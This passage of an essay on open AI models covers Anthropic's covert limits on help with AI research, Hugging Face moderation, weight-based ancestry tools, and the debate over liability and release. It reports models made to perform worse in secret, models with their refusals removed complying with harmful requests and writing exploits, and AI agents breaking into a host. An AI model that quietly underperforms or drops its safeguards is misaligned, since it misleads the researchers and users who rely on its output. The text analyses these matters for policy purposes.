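Labs therefore use technical measures too. They check customers' identities, look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data, and often show a summary instead of the model's full reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training a student model. Anthropic says it has sharply cut the data available to distillers, which suggests that such measures can work. But they have no effect on distillation from open models or from answers already published.

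In June 2026, Anthropic went further and limited help with AI research itself. Willison (2026), in *3 posts tagged “recursive-self-improvement”*, quotes the technical report that accompanied Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had added safeguards that made the model less effective at frontier language-model development, such as building pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for distributed training or AI chips. The safeguards altered the user's prompt or the model's internal activity, or applied a small amount of extra fine-tuning. Unlike Anthropic's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, these were invisible to users, who would get a worse answer without being told.

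Anthropic gave two reasons for the safeguards: recent models had become able to speed up their own development, and enforcing its existing terms "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers objected strongly to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported the complaint that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly refuse. Secrecy is especially harmful in research. If an agent quietly performs badly while testing a new training method, the researcher may conclude that the method doesn't work and publish that result, which others will then rely on.

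Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected to the limits themselves. In posts that Willison quotes, he argued that Anthropic was letting itself use the best model for frontier research while obstructing everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. He proposed instead that the leading lab stop using its best model for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. He reasoned that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing.

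That doesn't follow, because a rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one. Howard doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement and would rather open it to everyone. But the complaint about unequal treatment holds even if the proposed alternative would fail. The labs rely heavily on their own models for research. Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August.

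A lab could reasonably argue that restricting access is safer because it can supervise its own researchers but doesn't know what an anonymous customer will do with a better training pipeline. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would restrict access too, so the policy alone doesn't show the motive. A lab would give better evidence that safety was its main concern if it accepted limits on its own use, or gave independent safety researchers the access it denies to competitors.

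Anthropic changed the policy within about a day. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguards visible, according to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Fortune reported that flagged requests would go openly to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and that developers using the API would also get a reason. This dealt with the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it altogether.

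Fable 5 did best in Prime Intellect's August test on a small training recipe, so Anthropic's restriction probably doesn't affect such small-scale work, unless Prime Intellect had an exemption. When Anthropic's safeguards do flag an outsider's request and move it to Opus 4.8, the outsider might do better with Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 in the same test. The restriction would hinder outsiders more if closed models' lead grew or if Moonshot kept K3's successors private.

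## Governing the exchange: hosting sites, model ancestry and shared responsibility

Even a self-improvement loop with no owner needs places where contributors can find one another's work. Most use Hugging Face for models and datasets, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, for code. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that its 18 million users would not need Nvidia's hardware. The company that designs most AI chips would then also run the main site for sharing open models, so governments would know which company to contact.

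### What hosting sites can do

When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers showing it less prominently, asking the uploader to make it private, gating it, or disabling access.

Gating requires people to share a username and email address before they can download a model's files. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, approval is automatic unless the model's author chooses to review requests. The author can later block anyone, but blocked users keep the copies they have already downloaded. Gating is therefore a weak barrier, though it gives the author a list of people to warn if the model proves faulty.

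Hugging Face could also refuse uploads that don't name a parent model. The parent tag is optional, and most uploaders leave it blank. A compulsory tag would help only if someone checked it, since a careless uploader could enter anything.

Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly. It removed models that generated songs in Xi Jinping's voice but kept similar models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. In July 2026, a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would make fake nude pictures of women (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). In October, Hugging Face removed a version of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. Similar models, some from the same uploader, were still available a month later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face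 appears to be hosting a load of models*). The company did not explain why it had treated them differently.

The hosting site's content policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. Because the rule depends on what a model was designed to do, a model whose uploader has merely removed its refusals is a borderline case. The policy doesn't cover models that are unusually good at improving other models.

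GitHub can remove code in much the same way. In 2020, it took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program about three weeks later, but other people had re-uploaded it before then. Code is even easier to copy than models, because everyone who clones a project normally gets its full history.

### Copies elsewhere

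Copies of a model can remain available after the original is removed from a hosting site. When Ritch, an independent researcher, needed the language model MPT-7B for a study of model ancestry, the original was no longer on Hugging Face, but another user had uploaded a copy there.

File-sharing networks let users download models directly from one another. A model stays available only while somebody keeps a copy online, although Pirate Face, a catalogue of such files, advertises that they "can never be taken down". To help keep rare models available, LibreAGI, a members-only archive, gives members four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy of it exists.

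These archives are still small. According to *LibreAGI* (2026), the archive listed 33 items on 30 November, totalling 936 gigabytes, less than Kimi K3 alone would take up at four bits per parameter. All the original repositories were still on Hugging Face. Of the items, 23 were models that someone had modified to stop refusing requests. Members therefore seem to be saving what they expect a host to delete, which may not be what the next developer needs.

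A self-improvement loop depends on people noticing new work, testing it and building on it. Delisting a model from a hosting site makes all of this harder, even if file sharing preserves the model. Removal could therefore slow a loop considerably while doing little to stop one determined person from getting a particular model.

### Reading ancestry from weights

To act on a whole family of models, a host has to know which models belong to it. Tags are unreliable, but fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights so little that software can identify the parent from them.

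*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that reads 100–300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 gigabytes. The tool samples weights from the same positions in every model and measures how closely they match. It also compares other features, such as how much the weights vary from layer to layer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

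The same samples can show the proportions in which a merge combined its parents. Most merging methods combine the parents' weights in roughly fixed proportions, so the samples combine in those proportions too. The creator of Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to supply the list of possible parents.

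A close match between two models doesn't show which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third member of the family to find out. Suppose fine-tuning moves a parent's weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0) for child A and to (0, 1) for child B. From the parent, the directions to the two children are perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From A, the directions to the parent and B are 45 degrees apart, so the cosine is 0.71. When two models are compared this way, the one with the lower cosine is therefore the parent. In real families, the cosine averaged 0.02 when measured from the parent and 0.55 when measured from a child.

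Both methods compare weights position by position, at least in part. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) describes a measure that also works between models with different sizes and vocabularies. It expresses each layer in terms of the tokens the models share, then calculates an angle between the two models. The angle is 0 for identical models and about 1.57 radians (a right angle) for unrelated ones.

| Tool | Fine-tunes and similar derivatives | Merges | Compressed copies |
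|---|---|---|---|
| modelDNA | Correct parent for 13 of 13 | Within 0.011 of Monarch-7B's published recipe | Correct parent for a 4-bit Mistral copy, no firm verdict on a copy in another 4-bit format |
| Witness Overlap | Correct direction in 95.3% of tests | Placed below the shared base model in 96–97% | Correct direction in 97.0% at 8 bits |
| Spanner | Found 82 of 83 parent–child pairs | Median distance of 0.15 from parents | Distance of 0.02 at 8 bits, 0.26 at 4 and 0.53 at 3 |

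These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Spanner's 82 of 83 depends on a threshold at which 1% of unrelated pairs from different labs would count as related. The count fell to 78 when Ritch included separate models from the same lab among the unrelated pairs.

None of the tools can detect distillation, because a student model doesn't inherit its teacher's weights. Like tags, they miss borrowed harnesses, datasets and training recipes. Heavy further pretraining can also hide a family relationship. Neither Ritch nor Li and colleagues tested their methods against people trying to conceal a model's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeat fingerprints once considered robust.

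Cost is a smaller obstacle. Ritch estimated from timings on a few models that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters would cost about $30 in computing, not counting downloads. At that rate, fingerprinting the roughly 442,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face would cost about $13,000, plus the cost of the extra comparisons.

### Tracing faults and false accusations

A host with a reliable record of model ancestry could warn everyone who has built on a faulty model. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) maps about 400,000 models and datasets, and can be used to trace a model forward to everything derived from it or back to its ancestors and training data.

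Their map relies on what uploaders disclose. If half the links are missing at random, a warning reaches half of a model's children, a quarter of its grandchildren and an eighth of its great-grandchildren. Comparing weights avoids this problem because software can check each model directly against the faulty one, even if nobody documented the models in between.

This works best when the fault is in a base model, because any close relative may also have it. If the fault is in one fine-tune, software must distinguish that model's descendants from its siblings, which don't have the fault. Li and colleagues' method distinguished parent–child pairs from sibling pairs with only 82.4% accuracy. Finding student models that may have picked up a trait through distillation would require a separate search of training records.

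False alarms are a bigger problem when few models are related. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models descend from a faulty one, and a tool flags all 20 but also 1% of the others. That adds about 10 unrelated models, so a third of the warnings are wrong. modelDNA made no false matches in 107 comparisons, but a tool with a false-match rate of 1% would get the same result about a third of the time.

A real relationship between models can also lead to a false accusation. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a merged model's real parent off the list of candidates, modelDNA assigned 44% of the model's weights to a grandparent, which someone could read as evidence of copying. Ritch checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face and found two that the weights contradicted, plus several models that were closer to a different relative than to the labeled parent. Eight of those models had labels giving the instruction-tuned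 version of a Qwen model as the parent, but their weights nearly matched the base version, which may be an innocent mix-up.

Some developers have a reason to lie about a model's ancestry. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers both developers who hide that they copied a model and developers who falsely claim to have made a successful model's parent. A developer making the false claim could present the model's grandparent as its parent, and this might pass a simple similarity test.

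A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro model shows why similarity scores need to be compared with those of unrelated models. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between features of its weights and those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving the model from Qwen. The score was hard to interpret until people learned that unrelated models usually scored 0.3 to 0.7, and even then no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so their tool returns an inconclusive result when the evidence is weak. That caution is sensible for public accusations, but a host sending private safety warnings could accept more false alarms, because a wrongly flagged uploader would lose only the time it takes to run a test.

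### Who should be responsible

Identifying the contributors doesn't show which of them is to blame. One person might improve a model's programming ability, another might remove its refusals so that it will write violent fiction, and a third might build a harness that lets it work for days. Each change has an ordinary use, but the combination could help someone carry out a cyberattack that no earlier version could have enabled.

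Capability can also build up gradually. If each of 30 changes reduces the work needed for the next improvement by 3%, the total reduction is 60%. No single change would stand out if each were assessed separately. The EU's one-third rule has this weakness for training compute, and a limit on how much each change may raise a dangerous-capability score would have it too.

It makes more sense to hold modifiers liable for harm they knowingly added or concealed than to hold the last modifier liable. The second rule is simpler, and the last modifier chose to publish the final version and could have tested it. But that person may only have compressed the model, and may be an anonymous hobbyist who couldn't pay damages. A company could also avoid liability by leaving the final step to a volunteer.

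The base developer usually has more money and knows the model better, and it can foresee some changes. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after its safety restrictions were removed. Because removing refusals is common, a developer could reasonably be required to test a version without them before release. Making it pay for everything strangers later do with the model would be much harsher, and would probably persuade some companies to stop publishing weights.

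Hosts can see more of the chain than any contributor. But Rahman and colleagues counted about 3,800 new models a day on Hugging Face in the summer of 2025, far too many to test thoroughly. If hosts were liable for all of them, they would delete anything doubtful and push some users towards file sharing. The EU's Digital Services Act generally protects hosts from liability until they know about illegal content. This is a reasonable starting point, although a dangerous model may be legal.

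The most workable division of responsibility gives each party duties it can carry out. Base developers would test for predictable modifications, modifiers would disclose what they changed, and hosts would keep records of each model's ancestry and act on credible warnings. Hosts could catch gradual changes by having the few derivatives that become popular tested against the original base model instead of their immediate parents. Even if everyone had been careful, victims could still be left without compensation. A compulsory insurance fund for large developers and hosts could compensate them, but careful companies would then pay for other people's accidents.

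### A precedent from software

Software developers already coordinate repairs to shared code that no single organisation controls. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba privately reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component maintained by a small group of volunteers. Companies around the world had built it into their products, and nobody had a complete list of where it was used. The maintainers published a fix, the flaw received a standard number so everyone could refer to the same problem, and companies scanned their systems for affected versions. The American government ordered its civilian agencies to act, but nobody had to take charge of the whole response.

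A similar process for a faulty model could run like this:

1. A researcher reports the fault privately to the model's developer and the host.
2. An independent body gives the fault a number and provides a test for it.
3. The host uses tags and weight comparisons to find likely descendants.
4. Uploaders get a warning, and an affected model's page carries a notice until the model passes the test.
5. The developer publishes a repaired model.

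Hugging Face would have to change its reporting process to allow private reports. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, which could reveal a dangerous fault before anyone has fixed it.

The last step is much harder for models than for software. A programmer can often replace a faulty component without changing the rest of a product, but a fine-tuned model has the old base mixed into its weights, so its developer may have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired base. For closely related models, it might be possible to publish the repair as a task vector that people add to their own models, but they would have to check each time that it worked.

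Software also has better records because developers usually have to name a program's components for it to build or run, whereas a model runs without a parent tag. The precedent covers only faults that users want to fix. If users are warned that a family of models has become very good at improving AI, many will see that as a reason to use those models.

### Warning signs

Governments and hosts would have more time to respond if someone were watching for a recursive loop. The four tests suggest what to measure:

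| Test | Warning sign | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Later generations of one model family keep improving on hidden questions | Hugging Face, with an outside evaluator |
| Selection | Improvements accepted by public projects keep passing independent reruns as submissions multiply | Project maintainers or METR |
| Recursive gain | Newer open agents need less total work than older ones for an equally large improvement to the same model | Prime Intellect or university researchers |
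| Independence | Open agents beat closed ones at improving open models, and progress continues when companies stop releasing weights | PostTrainBench's developers and Epoch AI |

One of these signs has partly appeared. On PostTrainBench, TrainExplorer's system, running on the open-weight GLM-5.2, beat every closed agent in the comparison. But it had better software, and closed models still did better in Prime Intellect's optimizer contest. GLM-5.2 also came from a large company, so the result is little evidence of what volunteers could do if such companies stopped releasing models.

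None of the four signs is enough by itself. Open agents could overtake closed ones because a Chinese company released a strong model, and long lineages could improve by distilling from newer models. A simultaneous change in all four would be much harder to explain in other ways. Evaluators should therefore use fixed budgets, keep their questions private and count the resources used in failed attempts.

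Open projects should also record their expectations in advance, as Open Athena did when it published a forecast of the benchmark score for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model before training finished. A single surprise could just mean a bad forecast, but if several projects repeatedly beat their forecasts by a wide margin, outsiders would have a reason to look for the cause.

### The case against restricting the exchange

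Restrictions would remove some of the best opportunities for outside scrutiny. Anyone can follow Marin's experiments and failures, whereas a frontier lab chooses what to reveal about its own. If recursive improvement is possible, outsiders might notice it sooner in a public project than inside a company.

Safety researchers also need models whose inner workings they can examine. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. They could not have found this through an ordinary chat interface. Nief and colleagues' tests of hidden traits also depended on open models.

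Defenders use open models too. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company used a Chinese model in its investigation. Chinese models account for 41% of the site's downloads. If Western governments alone restricted releases, users could turn to these models, and Western developers would lose influence over what people build on.

Huang argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training every model from scratch. His company, Nvidia, profits when more organisations need chips, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A start-up that depends on a closed model can lose access when the provider changes its terms or becomes a competitor.

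The strongest political objection is the one Jeremy Howard raised against Anthropic's limits on AI research, that the labs would continue their own while everyone else fell behind. A large enough lead might become permanent. The objection is weaker against rules that also bind the labs.

### The reply from those who fear irreversible spread

People who favour restrictions also worry because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Kurtz sells protection against cyberattacks, but some evidence supports the concern. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

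Opponents of restrictions answer that criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts this but thinks there is a difference between a few skilled people removing safeguards and a popular website offering the modified models to everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, thinks a model that doesn't refuse is just an "answering machine" and need not have a harmful purpose. Both points can be true, since most users may be harmless while wider access still helps the few who aren't.

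Arditi is understandably torn, because the discovery about refusals helped both safety researchers and people who want to remove safeguards. A ban on publishing such findings would deprive both groups of them. Model weights are different because a developer can often give selected researchers access before a public release.

The value of waiting depends on what testing can achieve. Suppose publishing a model brings a benefit B each month, and carries a probability p of irreversible harm with cost H. If testing for m months would prevent a share d of that expected harm, waiting is worthwhile when

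d · p · H > m · B

If there is a 1% chance of harm 1,000 times as large as the monthly benefit, and tests would prevent half of that harm, a delay of up to five months is worthwhile. People who worry about concentrated power would add the harm from it to the right-hand side. Nobody has a good estimate of p or H, so the formula can't settle the dispute, but it shows why someone can favour a short delay and oppose a permanent ban.

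A delay prevents little harm if another company publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, and d then falls towards zero. An agreement among the few companies that publish near-frontier weights would therefore achieve more than rules for thousands of uploaders, but it would have to include the Chinese companies.
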